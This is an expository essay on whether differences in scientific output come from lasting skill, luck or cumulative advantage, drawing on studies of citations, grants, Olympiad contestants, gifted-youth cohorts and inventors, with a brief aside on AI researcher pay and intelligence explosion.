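Price found that the output of real authors resembles a version of the urn model in which each urn starts with one red ball and two black ones, so that two thirds of authors stop after their first paper. With a slight adjustment, the model also predicted that the most productive of a million authors would write about 3,400 papers. The record he knew of was 3,904, by the entomologist T. D. A. Cockerell. Zener had objected in 1970 that Simon's curve did not fit Lotka's most productive chemists. Price in turn dismissed the models of Shockley and Zener as "pseudo-derivations".

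Fitting curves could not settle this argument, because a population with large, permanent differences in skill can produce exactly the same distribution as Price's urns. Suppose each researcher has a fixed probability p of succeeding at every attempt, unaffected by earlier successes, and stops at the first failure. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across researchers, the share with at least n successes is the average of pⁿ over that range, which is again 1/(n + 1).

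The return to skill is zero in the urn model but enormous in this second population, where each researcher has a fixed probability of success. A researcher with a probability of 0.5 has one success on average, and one with a probability of 0.99 has 99. Following every career paper by paper would not distinguish the two populations, because in both, 11 out of 12 researchers who have had ten successes go on to an eleventh. This happens in the urn model because earlier successes improve a researcher's chances, and in the second population because most of the weaker researchers have already dropped out.

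### The Matthew effect

The urn models do not explain how one success causes another in real science. The sociologist Robert Merton gave an answer in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drawing largely on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that, for comparable work, famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have.

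The effect appears mainly when scientists of unequal fame write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. Merton describes a case in which a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name. When the committee learned who had written it, it found that the paper had merit after all.

Undeserved credit alone would change a scientist's reputation but not their output. Merton argues that recognition also brings resources. Honoured scientists get better facilities, and universities with a strong record get more money, which attracts the most promising students. These advantages lead to more discoveries, and so to more recognition. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton adds that the gaps widen only until other processes hold them back. Price's urns include no such process,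 so every success makes the next one more likely until the researcher fails and stops. Price also left out the second half of the verse, so researchers in his model never lose what they have.

In Merton's account of cumulative advantage, the initial advantages that can grow include trained ability as well as a scientist's position and resources. A small difference in skill can therefore become a large difference in output. The process can also create skill. Of 55 American Nobel laureates, 34 had worked under other laureates when they were young, and many of them said that this was how they had learned to recognise important problems.

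A young scientist who wins a place in a great laboratory by luck may leave with better research taste than an equally able rival who did not get in. That taste is a real skill, even though she gained it through luck, and an AI system might be able to acquire it. A larger grant or a well-known name would also give her an advantage, but one unrelated to how well she thinks.

Merton reports that six American universities awarded 22 percent of all doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 percent of the doctorates earned by future Nobel laureates. These universities may have trained their students better, chosen better students, or given them better connections. Empirical tests of the Matthew effect have to separate these explanations, which is hard because the best students and the best laboratories seek each other out.

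### Large rewards for small differences

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can lead to large differences in income. This superstar effect requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that a larger quantity of lesser work is a poor substitute for it. Recorded music meets both conditions, because millions of people can listen to the same singer, and two mediocre songs don't make up for one good one. A plumber can serve only one customer at a time, so even the best plumber can't take over the market.

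AI companies now provide an extreme example. *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, roughly estimates that annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for the best-paid researchers at the leading companies. Those researchers earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues.

Epoch AI argues that the best AI researchers may be paid a hundred times as much as ordinary ones without being anywhere near a hundred times better, because AI research satisfies both of Rosen's conditions. Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT, so one improvement to the underlying model reaches all of them. Suppose that a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and can adopt only one of two new methods. One researcher's method saves 1 percent, or $100 million, and another's saves 1.1 percent, or $110 million. The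 company could pay the second researcher up to $10 million a year more for work that is only a tenth better.

The second condition holds because computing power is scarce. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. An excellent researcher gains insights from three of them, and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers helps little if they all gain the same two insights. The excellent researcher is therefore worth a great deal to the company, despite gaining only 50 percent more insights than a very good one.

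Pay may also reflect things other than research skill. Researchers who change companies bring the results of expensive experiments that their new employers have not run, and many also manage teams. Companies racing to automate much of human work may pay enormous sums for a slightly better chance of winning. Meta reportedly offered OpenAI researchers pay packages of $100 million.

Pay can also understate differences in output, as it did in the laboratories of the 1950s. Shockley observed that the best researchers of his time earned perhaps 50 to 100 percent more than the average, while publishing ten times as much or more. Pay at AI companies in 2026, by contrast, may greatly overstate differences in skill. The labour economist David Autor (2026) notes in *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides, that wages need not be proportional to skill when a worker's output cannot be separated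 from the worker's job, equipment or customers. Adler (2005) reports in *Stardom and Talent* that economists do not agree on how talent relates to success even in the arts, where the theory began.

Epoch AI applies this question to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Simulating one of the best researchers could speed up progress much more than simulating an average one if the best really are a hundred times better, but the advantage would be much smaller if the superstar effect explains most of the pay gap. Epoch AI doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely heavily on this point, and those people could also appeal to the number of AI researchers a company could run.

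Skill still matters in Rosen's theory. In the example with ten experiments, better judgement yields 50 percent more insights from the same computing power, and no number of ordinary researchers can match that. It is uncertain whether most of science resembles this example. Merton notes that the physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, and that it took 30 other scientists to match his contributions to them. For those discoveries, a larger number of scientists did replace an exceptional one.

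The superstar effect applies to rewards, so it cannot directly explain why some people write more papers, but it may help explain citations. Merton cites a finding that a chemist reads only about 0.5 percent of the articles in chemistry journals. If readers choose only the best-known paper on each topic, a slightly better paper could collect most of the citations.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

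Different processes can produce the same distribution of output, so its shape alone cannot identify the process. When independent skills multiply, output follows a log-normal curve, and Epoch AI points out that this would give pay the same heavy tail as the superstar effect. Cumulative advantage produces a power-law tail, but fixed differences in ability can too. Even perfect publication counts would therefore not be enough to determine the return to skill.

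Other kinds of evidence can do better, because the explanations lead to different expectations about what happens before, during and outside a career:

| Observation | If lasting skill differences dominate | If cumulative advantage dominates | If the superstar effect dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability tests before the career begins | Scores predict later output well, if the tests cover the right skills | Scores predict output only as far as they affect early success | Small differences in scores go with large differences in reward |
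| Chance award of a grant or prize to one of two equal candidates | The winner's lead fades when the money runs out | The winner's lead lasts or grows | The winner's reward rises only if the market takes the award as a sign of quality |
| The same task with the same equipment, judged without names | Large gaps remain | Gaps shrink, except where success has built skill | Gaps in quality are much smaller than gaps in pay |
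| Growth in the market for the work | Gaps in output stay the same | Gaps in output change only if resources do | Gaps in pay widen |

A chance award can distinguish Price's urn model from the model with fixed probabilities, which publication records cannot do. In the urn model, giving a researcher one extra red ball at the start raises the chance of a first success from 1/2 to 2/3 and improves every later chance. In the model with fixed probabilities, a free success adds one to the researcher's total but doesn't change the chance of later successes.

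More than one process may operate at once, so the observations are most informative together. Suppose early test scores predict output poorly, but experienced researchers still differ greatly on the same task with the same equipment. The likely explanation would be skill they acquired during their careers, or a talent the tests missed. An AI developer would then have reason to look for ways to train that skill, even though no one could have identified the best researchers in advance.

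## Career records and surveys that separate skill from luck and resources

A scientist with one famous paper may have been lucky, but luck should roughly even out over fifty papers. The differences that remain between scientists may come from talent, a good laboratory or a famous name.

### A random draw multiplied by a personal constant

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016) is the best-known attempt to measure the role of luck. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues started with 236,884 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals and selected the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They measured each paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication.

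A physicist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers, so someone who writes 50 papers has a one in five chance that it is among the first ten. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his first paper, while John Fenn won the chemistry prize for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists publish their most-cited paper in the first two decades of their career because that is when they publish the most. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers, the timing looked the same. This suggests that research skill grows little after the first few papers, at least as far as citations can measure it.

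If luck were all that mattered, every paper by every physicist would be a draw from the same distribution, and physicists would differ only in how many draws they took. Sinatra and colleagues tested this and rejected it, because some physicists had high citation counts across all their papers. They proposed instead that

citations = Q × p,

where p is the luck of the individual paper, drawn from one distribution for everybody, and Q is a constant that belongs to the author.

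The estimated variance of the natural logarithm is 0.21 for Q and 0.93 for luck. An increase of one standard deviation in Q therefore multiplies a paper's citations by 1.6, and the same increase in luck multiplies them by 2.6. For a single paper, Q accounts for 18 percent of the variance in log citations. But luck changes from paper to paper while Q stays the same, so Q accounts for 85 percent of the variance between authors in average log citations over 25 papers.

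The number of papers per physicist has a spread of 1.8, and its correlation with Q is about 0.34. Multiplying Q by the number of papers gives a rough measure of career citations with luck removed, and this measure has an output spread of about 2.3. Writing more papers adds more citations to a physicist's expected best paper when Q is high. A physicist with a Q of 10, about three standard deviations above the median, can expect the best of 100 papers to collect 250 citations, and doubling the number of papers would add more than 50. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 can expect about 30 citations for the best of 100 papers, and doubling the number would add seven.

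To check that Q is constant, Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95 percent of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) applies the same model to fields outside science, such as film and music. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that a person's best works tend to come close together, although the streak can begin at any time, so a constant Q describes differences between people better than the course of one career.

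### How often scientists change rank

Scientists' publishing output relative to their peers is also fairly stable. Kwiek and Szymula's *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* followed about 324,000 scientists in 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. It compared each scientist with others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, and gave more weight to papers in more prestigious journals. Of those in the top fifth by output during years 5 to 14 of their careers, 60 percent were still there in the following decade. Only 1.6 percent of the bottom fifth rose to the top fifth, and 1.1 percent of the top fifth fell to the bottom fifth.

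If ranks were pure chance, 20 percent of the top fifth in one decade would stay there in the next. If log output follows a bell curve in each decade, a figure of 60 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75 between the two decades. Roughly three quarters of the variance in a decade's output would then come from factors that persist between decades.

Kwiek and Szymula summarise the record of 2,883 top Italian scientists. Of these, 55 percent stayed at the top in the next four-year period, and 35 percent stayed there through both of the next two. The chance of staying therefore rose from 55 percent the first time to about 64 percent the second. Lasting differences in skill would produce this rise, but so would cumulative advantage, as in Price's urn model.

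Both this study and the one by Sinatra and colleagues also leave out everyone who gave up research early. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (Petersen, Riccaboni and colleagues, 2012) examined how the yearly output of 300 physicists fluctuates, then simulated scientists competing for opportunities on the strength of their past output. When only recent output counted, as it does for people on short contracts, many simulated careers ended early after a run of bad luck, although nobody lacked talent. If real careers end this way, the survivors were luckier than average at the start, and their records understate the role of luck.

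### Whether reputation could produce Q

Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know where Q comes from. It may reflect a scientist's education, institution, gender or field, and the equation would be the same if it did. They checked that no single collaborator accounts for it, but a scientist who spends a whole career at a rich university has a constant advantage that looks the same as talent in the model. In *New study*, a Northeastern University news article about the work, Sinatra said that Q is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" and describes how the scientific community perceives a person's output.

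Reputation alone can produce some of the patterns taken as evidence for Q. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. Simulated authors copied most of their citations from the reference lists of recent papers, and the probability of copying a citation grew with the logarithm of the cited scientist's total citations. Another 10 percent of citations were self-citations. In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations went to papers at random, this would happen about 0.2 percent of the time.

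Simkin also argues that Sinatra and colleagues miscalculated one of the curves they used to reject the pure-luck model. With the curve corrected, the model with Q still fits better, but by much less.

The simulation shows that reputation could produce differences like those in Q, but not that it does. All of Simkin's simulated scientists publish their 25 papers at once, so the model cannot test whether Q stays constant over a career. Simkin's own figures suggest that citations reflect merit to some degree. A list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists includes fewer than 1 percent of mathematicians but 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The other 16, including Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, are not on the list.

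Prizes allow a more direct measure of the effect of reputation, because a prize cannot improve a paper that is already in print. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) studied American biomedical scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment. It compared citations to papers they had published beforehand with citations to similar papers by other scientists. The appointment raised citations only slightly and for a short time. The effect was larger for papers whose quality was hard to judge and for scientists who had been less well known. A single honour is therefore unlikely to explain much of a distinguished scientist's citation record. The study is weaker evidence about reputation that builds up slowly from the start of a career, since most of these scientists were already prominent when they were appointed.

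Timing can also help separate lasting differences from temporary ones. If one success helps the next for a while, works close together in a career should be more similar in impact than works far apart. If the cause is permanent, the time between works shouldn't matter. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, applied this test to programmers who publish packages, which are free software that other programs can build on. They measured a package's impact by how many others came to depend on it.

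A permanent personal factor explained about a quarter of the variance in impact, somewhat more than the 18 percent that Q explains for a physicist's single paper. In the main analysis, it accounted for only about a fifth of the similarity between neighbouring works, and the rest faded as works got further apart. That split is fragile because Ibrahim and Zaki had no direct measurements for 2020 to 2022 and interpolated them, which makes neighbouring values look more alike than they are. When they removed the interpolated values, the permanent factor's share rose to 35 percent in one half of the sample and to 100 percent in the other.

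They also avoid calling the permanent factor "ability", because it includes a programmer's visibility and position on the platform. The factor's weight showed no detectable change after ChatGPT's release, but only a large change would have been detectable.

### Inventors who change employers

Job changes make it easier to separate an employer's contribution from a person's own. If an inventor files four patents a year at one company and four at the next, while her former colleagues continue to file one each, her higher output is evidently due to her. If she files only one a year after the move, her earlier output was probably due to the first company. With enough moves, a statistician can estimate a constant contribution for each inventor and each firm.

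Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral, Hegde and Peeters used 37 years of American patents to separate the effects of inventors from those of firms in *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (2021). They estimate that differences between inventors explain five to ten times as much of the variance in inventors' output as differences between firms do. The most talented inventors tended to work with other talented inventors, but at firms that otherwise contributed less to invention.

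This is good evidence that the employer's equipment and organisation don't create most of the spread among inventors. It is weaker evidence for skill in the narrow sense, because inventors also take their contacts and reputation to a new job. They also choose when to move, and may do so when they expect to remain productive. The constant is estimated imprecisely for inventors with only a few patents, and the errors make inventors look more different from each other than they are.

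### Grants won and lost by a narrow margin

Funding agencies sometimes come close to awarding early success by chance, which helps to distinguish cumulative advantage from skill. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that awards €250,000 to scientists who have recently finished a doctorate. Committees rank the applicants and fund everyone above a cutoff. Those just above and just below it have almost the same scores, so small accidents of judgement largely decide who wins. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers:

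| Later outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in further grants than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. No such gap appeared between other neighbouring ranks. Part of the difference arose because losers stopped applying. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, about 44 percent of the narrow winners and 25 percent of the narrow losers succeeded.

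In Merton's account of cumulative advantage, the extra resources then lead to more discoveries. Bol and colleagues found no sign of this, although the grant did improve the winners' careers. Higher-ranked applicants had more papers and citations both before and after the competition, but neither measure jumped at the funding cutoff.

If this holds generally, unequal funding explains less of the spread in output than Merton's theory implies, and lasting personal differences may explain more. But the result covers only one grant and applicants near the cutoff, in a country where a rejected applicant may still be able to work on someone else's project. It doesn't show the effect of losing every competition for twenty years, which would surely make a scientist publish less.

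American evidence gives even less support to the idea that early money raises output. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compares applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The narrow losers later outperformed the narrow winners by 21 percent. The paper attributes this to the setback itself. Selection could also explain it, because if rejection discourages weaker applicants most, the losers who remain will be better on average than the winners, even if they learned nothing from failing.

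Larger differences in funding also go with small differences in output. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) compared Canadian university researchers in three disciplines over four years. Researchers with larger grants from the main science council had slightly more papers and citations, and the gain from each extra dollar usually shrank as grants grew. Those who also had money from the health research council did no better than those without it. These correlations could overstate the effect of money, because better researchers probably win larger grants, or understate it, because some researchers need large grants for expensive experiments.

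### What professors would give up for research funding

None of these studies measures how much a researcher would produce with a given amount of time and money. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, try to estimate this from how much salary professors would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties, rather than from paper counts.

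For example, suppose each extra bag of fertiliser gives a farmer α tonnes of wheat, which she sells at p per tonne. She will pay at most pα for one more bag than she can buy on the market. A neighbour who offers twice as much must expect twice as much wheat from it. An observer who knows the price of wheat can therefore work out from their offers what both farmers believe about α, without seeing a harvest.

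Research has no market price, so Bertolotti and colleagues need a fuller model. Each professor divides working time between research, raising money and other duties, and values salary, research output and free time. Output is

Y = α × B^γ × R^(1 − γ),

where B is the research budget, R is the time spent on research, and γ, between 0 and 1, describes how much the work depends on money. If two professors have the same budget, hours and γ, and one has twice the α, that professor produces twice as much. The estimates of γ are plausible, with the highest averages in chemistry and engineering and the lowest in the social sciences.

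The answers come from a survey of professors at about 150 major American universities. Of the 131,672 people who received an invitation, 3.3 percent completed it, and 4,003 remained in the final sample. Their publication and grant records were much like those of the people who didn't respond. The professors considered four hypothetical offers from their university, each lasting five years:

1. $250,000 more in guaranteed research funding
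2. $1 million more in guaranteed research funding
3. no administrative duties
4. 20 more hours of duties a month

The professors gave the lowest salary at which they would accept each job offer. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. Bertolotti and colleagues then found the values of α and γ that best fit each professor's answers.

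Within broad fields such as the natural sciences, a professor at the 90th percentile had about 52 times the productivity of one at the 10th. After adjusting for narrower fields and for characteristics such as rank, age and type of research, the ratio was still 29. On a bell curve, these percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so s is ln 52 ÷ 2.56 = 1.54 before the adjustment and ln 29 ÷ 2.56 = 1.31 after it. The output spreads are about 4.7 and 3.7.

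These spreads are much larger than the 2.3 for the physicists' career citations. Someone three standard deviations above the median has about 13 times the median output if the spread is 2.3, and about 50 times if it is 3.7. The difference in who was studied probably explains much of the disagreement. Sinatra and colleagues studied only physicists who kept publishing for decades, whereas the survey includes professors of every kind, some of whom do little research. Citations also vary more in this wider group. The ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile is 56 after adjusting for field, which implies a spread of 4.8.

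Bertolotti and colleagues also report that the output of the most productive professors follows a power law. They base this on straight-line fits to the top 20 percent and the top 1 percent (only about 40 people), but such fits can't rule out a log-normal tail.

They calculate that productivity accounts for 46 percent of the variance in log output, or 80 percent if one ignores how productivity varies with funding, time and γ. By their formula, the drop means that estimated productivity tends to be higher where budget and hours contribute less. This may be partly an artefact, because γ affects how the model divides output between productivity and resources. "About half" is therefore a rough estimate of how much of the spread would remain if everybody had the same resources.

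The main caveat is that α measures what professors believe about their own productivity. An overconfident professor will offer to give up too much salary for funding and look more productive than she is, and a diffident one will look less productive. If half of the variance in the adjusted estimates came from such errors, the true output spread would be 2.5 instead of 3.7. Professors with higher estimates did have more publications and citations, which is some reassurance. Another weakness is that the offers were hypothetical, so a careless answer cost nobody any salary.

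Differences in taste can also appear as differences in productivity. A professor who cares little about money will give up more salary for research, even if she is no better at it. The model accounts for such preferences only through a single index that summarises each person's job, background and kind of work, so some differences in taste can remain. For these reasons, Bertolotti and colleagues call their results "plausible upper bounds".

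They also can't separate fixed ability from advantages a professor has accumulated. A professor with a well-equipped laboratory and excellent doctoral students will get more from an extra dollar than an equally able colleague without them, and α includes that difference. The survey thus removes the effects of current funding, working hours and most of the luck of individual projects from the spread in output, but not the lasting effects of earlier luck.

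If the estimates are nevertheless roughly right, American universities distribute research money badly. Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that the best division of existing funds and duties within each broad field would raise total output by about 130 to 160 percent. Budgets would become slightly more equal, and the gain would come largely from giving the money to different people. Those people would be hard to find, because rank, age, gender and publication record together explain little of who has too much funding and who has too little.

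## Test scores and later discoveries

An 18-year-old taking an exam has no laboratory, grants or scientific reputation yet, so the score cannot reflect the accumulated advantages that might explain the results of the survey of professors. Schooling and family still affect scores, and a high score can lead to opportunities, but researchers can check for both effects.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

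The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils. Each country sends up to six people, who try to solve six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000 and counted their mathematical papers and citations up to 2015. About 22 percent had earned a doctorate in mathematics.

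Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 percent more papers, 4.3 percent more citations, and a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate. Points on the two hardest problems were stronger predictors than points on the other four.

Agarwal and Gaule estimate gains of 0.0261 log units per point for papers and 0.0434 for citations. The scores have a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so the return to one standard deviation of ability is a factor of e^(0.0261 × 11.3), or 1.34, for papers and e^(0.0434 × 11.3), or 1.63, for citations.

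Many contestants published nothing, so Agarwal and Gaule added one to every count before taking logarithms, and both figures strictly apply to the count plus one. For someone with one paper, a 34 percent rise in the count plus one means 1.7 papers, not 1.34. The figures also include the effect of a higher score on career choice, since a contestant who goes into banking, for example, writes no papers, however good a mathematician she would have been.

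Differences were much larger for the highest honours. Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists who later earned a mathematics doctorate with 9,049 people who earned theirs at one of the ten top-ranked universities. The gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. This comparison is based on very few winners, since fewer than ten of the 4,710 contestants won a Fields Medal. The prize also has an age limit of 40, which favours people who start early.

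A fiftyfold difference in the chance of a prize can come from a much smaller difference in output. Suppose that one in 1,000 graduates of the top universities does work good enough for a Fields Medal. On a bell curve, that threshold is 3.1 standard deviations above the graduates' average. For 5 percent of gold medallists to reach it, their average needs to be only about 1.45 standard deviations higher than the graduates'. If each standard deviation multiplies output by 2.3, as it does for the physicists' career citations, a typical gold medallist would produce 3.3 times as much as a typical graduate.

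The medal itself might also help a career, by giving a young mathematician confidence or a place at a better university. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants just above and just below the cutoffs for bronze, silver and gold. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 a silver. A better medal raised the number of later papers by about 1 percent, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 12 percent to a rise of 16 percent. The test rules out a very large effect, but not one as large as the difference associated with six extra points on the contest. It also measures only the effect of the medal, and a high score may encourage even a contestant who just misses one.

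Circumstances made a large difference even in this group. At the same score, contestants from low-income countries produced 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than those from rich countries. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that a contestant from a low-income country would need about 12 extra points, slightly more than one standard deviation, to make up for either gap.

### Restricted range and measurement error

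One standard deviation among Olympiad contestants is a small difference by the standards of the general population, because the contestants were selected through several rounds of national competition. Suppose they were everyone at least four standard deviations above the average in mathematical ability, about one person in 30,000. If ability follows a bell curve, the standard deviation within that group is only 0.22 of the population's, or about 3 points on an IQ scale.

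This problem, known as restriction of range, can greatly weaken correlations. If ability had a correlation of 0.5 with log output in the whole population, the correlation among the contestants would be only 0.12. Someone who looked only at the contestants might wrongly conclude that ability hardly mattered, because they were chosen to have almost the same ability.

Luck in the scores has a similar effect. A contestant may have met a similar problem the week before, or have a cold on the day. Such accidents weaken the relation between score and later output, and they weaken it most in a narrow group, where true differences are small. If half of the variance in scores came from luck, a standard deviation of true ability would be worth more than a standard deviation of the score:

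| What one standard deviation refers to | Return for papers | Return for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants' scores, as measured | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Contestants' ability, if half the variance in scores is luck | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| The population's ability, if the contestants' scores are free of luck and their ability has half the population's spread | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| The same, if their ability has 0.22 of the population's spread | 3.9 | 9.7 |

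The third row may be more accurate than the fourth because a place on the team is much harder to win in some countries than in others, so the contestants' abilities vary more than they would under a single worldwide cutoff. Both rows also assume that each step in ability multiplies output by the same factor, all the way down to the average person. This can't be literally true, since the average person writes no mathematical papers.

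### Olympiads in other sciences

Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, extended the work to physics, chemistry, informatics and biology. Of about 2,100 people who won at least one of 126 major scientific prizes between 2010 and 2023, 107 (5 percent) had competed in an international Olympiad. One in 56 gold medallists in mathematics had won such a prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 former undergraduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison. In a later version, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) report higher figures: Olympiad medallists win 10 percent of the most prestigious prizes, and three in 100 gold medallists in mathematics win one.

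In the 2024 version, former mathematics contestants make up 82 percent of the Olympiad prizewinners. They won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than informatics or physics contestants won in any field. Chemistry contestants won one prize and biology contestants none. The biology Olympiad began only in 1990, so its contestants have had little time to win prizes, but that explanation fits chemistry less well because its Olympiad began in 1968.

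One explanation is that contest problems resemble research in mathematics more than research in chemistry, where a good idea still needs months of lab work. Jones's model would predict this, since thinking makes up nearly all of the work in pure mathematics. Another explanation is that mathematics contests attract the most able pupils, whatever field they later enter. The prizes outside mathematics fit the second explanation better.

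### Differences within the top 1 percent

According to the threshold hypothesis, ability helps a career only up to a certain level, beyond which other qualities determine who succeeds. If this were true of science, a researcher with more ability than any human might gain little from the extra ability.

The main evidence against it comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 Americans who did very well as children on the SAT, a test meant for 17-year-olds applying to university. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports on the study's highest-scoring group, 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01 percent for their age before they were 13. By their early thirties, 52 percent of the men and 54 percent of the women had doctorates, including degrees in medicine and law, compared with 28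 and 24 percent in earlier groups from the top 1 percent. About 15 percent of the highest-scoring group held a patent, compared with roughly 1 percent of American adults. Among those who had qualified through the mathematics half of the test, 19 percent held one.

Lubinski and colleagues also surveyed 586 former graduate students from leading American science, mathematics and engineering programmes. They were more likely to hold patents (27 percent) than the people identified by the test at age 12, as one would expect of people already training as scientists and engineers. But the two groups were about equally likely to have a tenured or tenure-track post at a top-50 university. A single test at age 12 thus identified future professors about as well as admission to a leading doctoral programme did.

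A comparison within the top 1 percent is a more direct test of the threshold hypothesis. Lubinski and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Wai, Lubinski and Benbow of 1,975 people who had taken the test in the 1970s. By age 33, the top quarter of this group had significantly more doctorates in mathematics and science, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities than the bottom quarter. This result is hard to reconcile with a threshold anywhere below the top 1 percent.

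Part of the difference may come from how adults treated the children. Talent searches invite high scorers to summer courses that teach a year of school mathematics or science in three weeks, and learning at 12 that she is one in 10,000 may change a child's choice of career. Nobody has run the equivalent of the near-medal test on these data. Patents and university posts are crude measures, since they show that the ablest children more often became inventors and professors, but not how much they discovered.

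### Inventors in Finland

Finnish records avoid the problem of studying only exceptional people. Most Finnish men do military service at around 20 and take a reasoning test when they start. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Origins of Inventors*, linked the results for about 350,000 men born between 1961 and 1984 to European patent records. Of these men, 4,754 appeared in the records as inventors. The researchers used the part of the test on reasoning about shapes, because schooling seems to affect it least.

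Men who scored at the very top of the test were five to six times as likely to become inventors as men who scored in the middle. If "the very top" means the highest 1 percent, who on a bell curve average 2.7 standard deviations above the middle, each additional standard deviation multiplied the chance of becoming an inventor by about 1.9.

Aghion and colleagues describe the relation as convex, meaning that it steepens as scores rise. Much of the steepening comes from plotting scores as percentiles, which are further apart in ability near the top of a bell curve. After adjusting for family background, men between the 91st and 95th percentiles were 2.4 percentage points more likely to invent than men between the 31st and 40th, and the top 5 percent were a further 1.2 points ahead. The second increase is between five and six times as steep as the first per percentile, but only about one and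 a half times as steep per standard deviation. The curve would also steepen if each standard deviation multiplied the chance of inventing by the same factor. So the data show that the gains continue to the top of the range, but not that each step up multiplies the chance by more than the last.

Cleverer men tend to have richer and better-educated parents, who might help them become inventors in other ways. To check this, Aghion and colleagues compared 82,054 men with brothers born no more than three years before or after them, since brothers share their parents' income, education and connections. In this sample, scoring in the top 5 percent raised the chance of inventing by 3.5 percentage points before comparing brothers and by 3.2 points after. Family background therefore explains little of the effect. The result did not hold for brothers born in the same year, but very few of them were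 inventors.

Still, the full statistical model, which includes test scores, region, age, and parents' income, education and occupation, explains only 1.7 percent of the variance in who becomes an inventor. Test scores contribute the most, about 0.8 percent of the variance. These figures are low partly because no model can explain much of the variance in an outcome that is rare and largely unpredictable for each person. About 19 percent of the inventors scored in the top 5 percent, which makes men in that group about 4.5 times as likely to invent as everybody else, yet that difference alone would explain only 0.6 percent of the variance. Ability changes the odds a great deal, but about 95 percent of the men in the top 5 percent never patented anything.

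The same test was a much weaker guide to who became a doctor or a lawyer, so the return to a given ability evidently depends on the job. Scores accounted for 66 percent of the variance the model explained for inventors, but 8 percent for doctors and 5 percent for lawyers, whose parents' education mattered far more.

### Ability among the highest earners

Swedish data on pay seem to support the threshold hypothesis. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) uses data on about 59,000 men who had taken the Swedish army's test. Average ability rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor ($57,300) a year and then levelled off, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them, as Fortune (2023) reported. Differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament were also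 unrelated to their ability, according to Linköping University (2023).

The Swedish test detects differences at the top poorly. It grades men from 1 to 9, and about 15 percent of the sample scored 8 or 9, according to figures quoted by the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023). The best man in a thousand therefore scores at most one grade above anyone else in the top tenth.

The relevant question for the return to research skill is how much the most able people earn, rather than how able the top earners are. If pay, like research output in the earlier example, is ability multiplied by luck, and luck varies far more than ability, the very highest earners will be mainly the luckiest people. Their average ability may then hardly rise from one pay bracket to the next, even though doubling anyone's ability would still double their expected pay.

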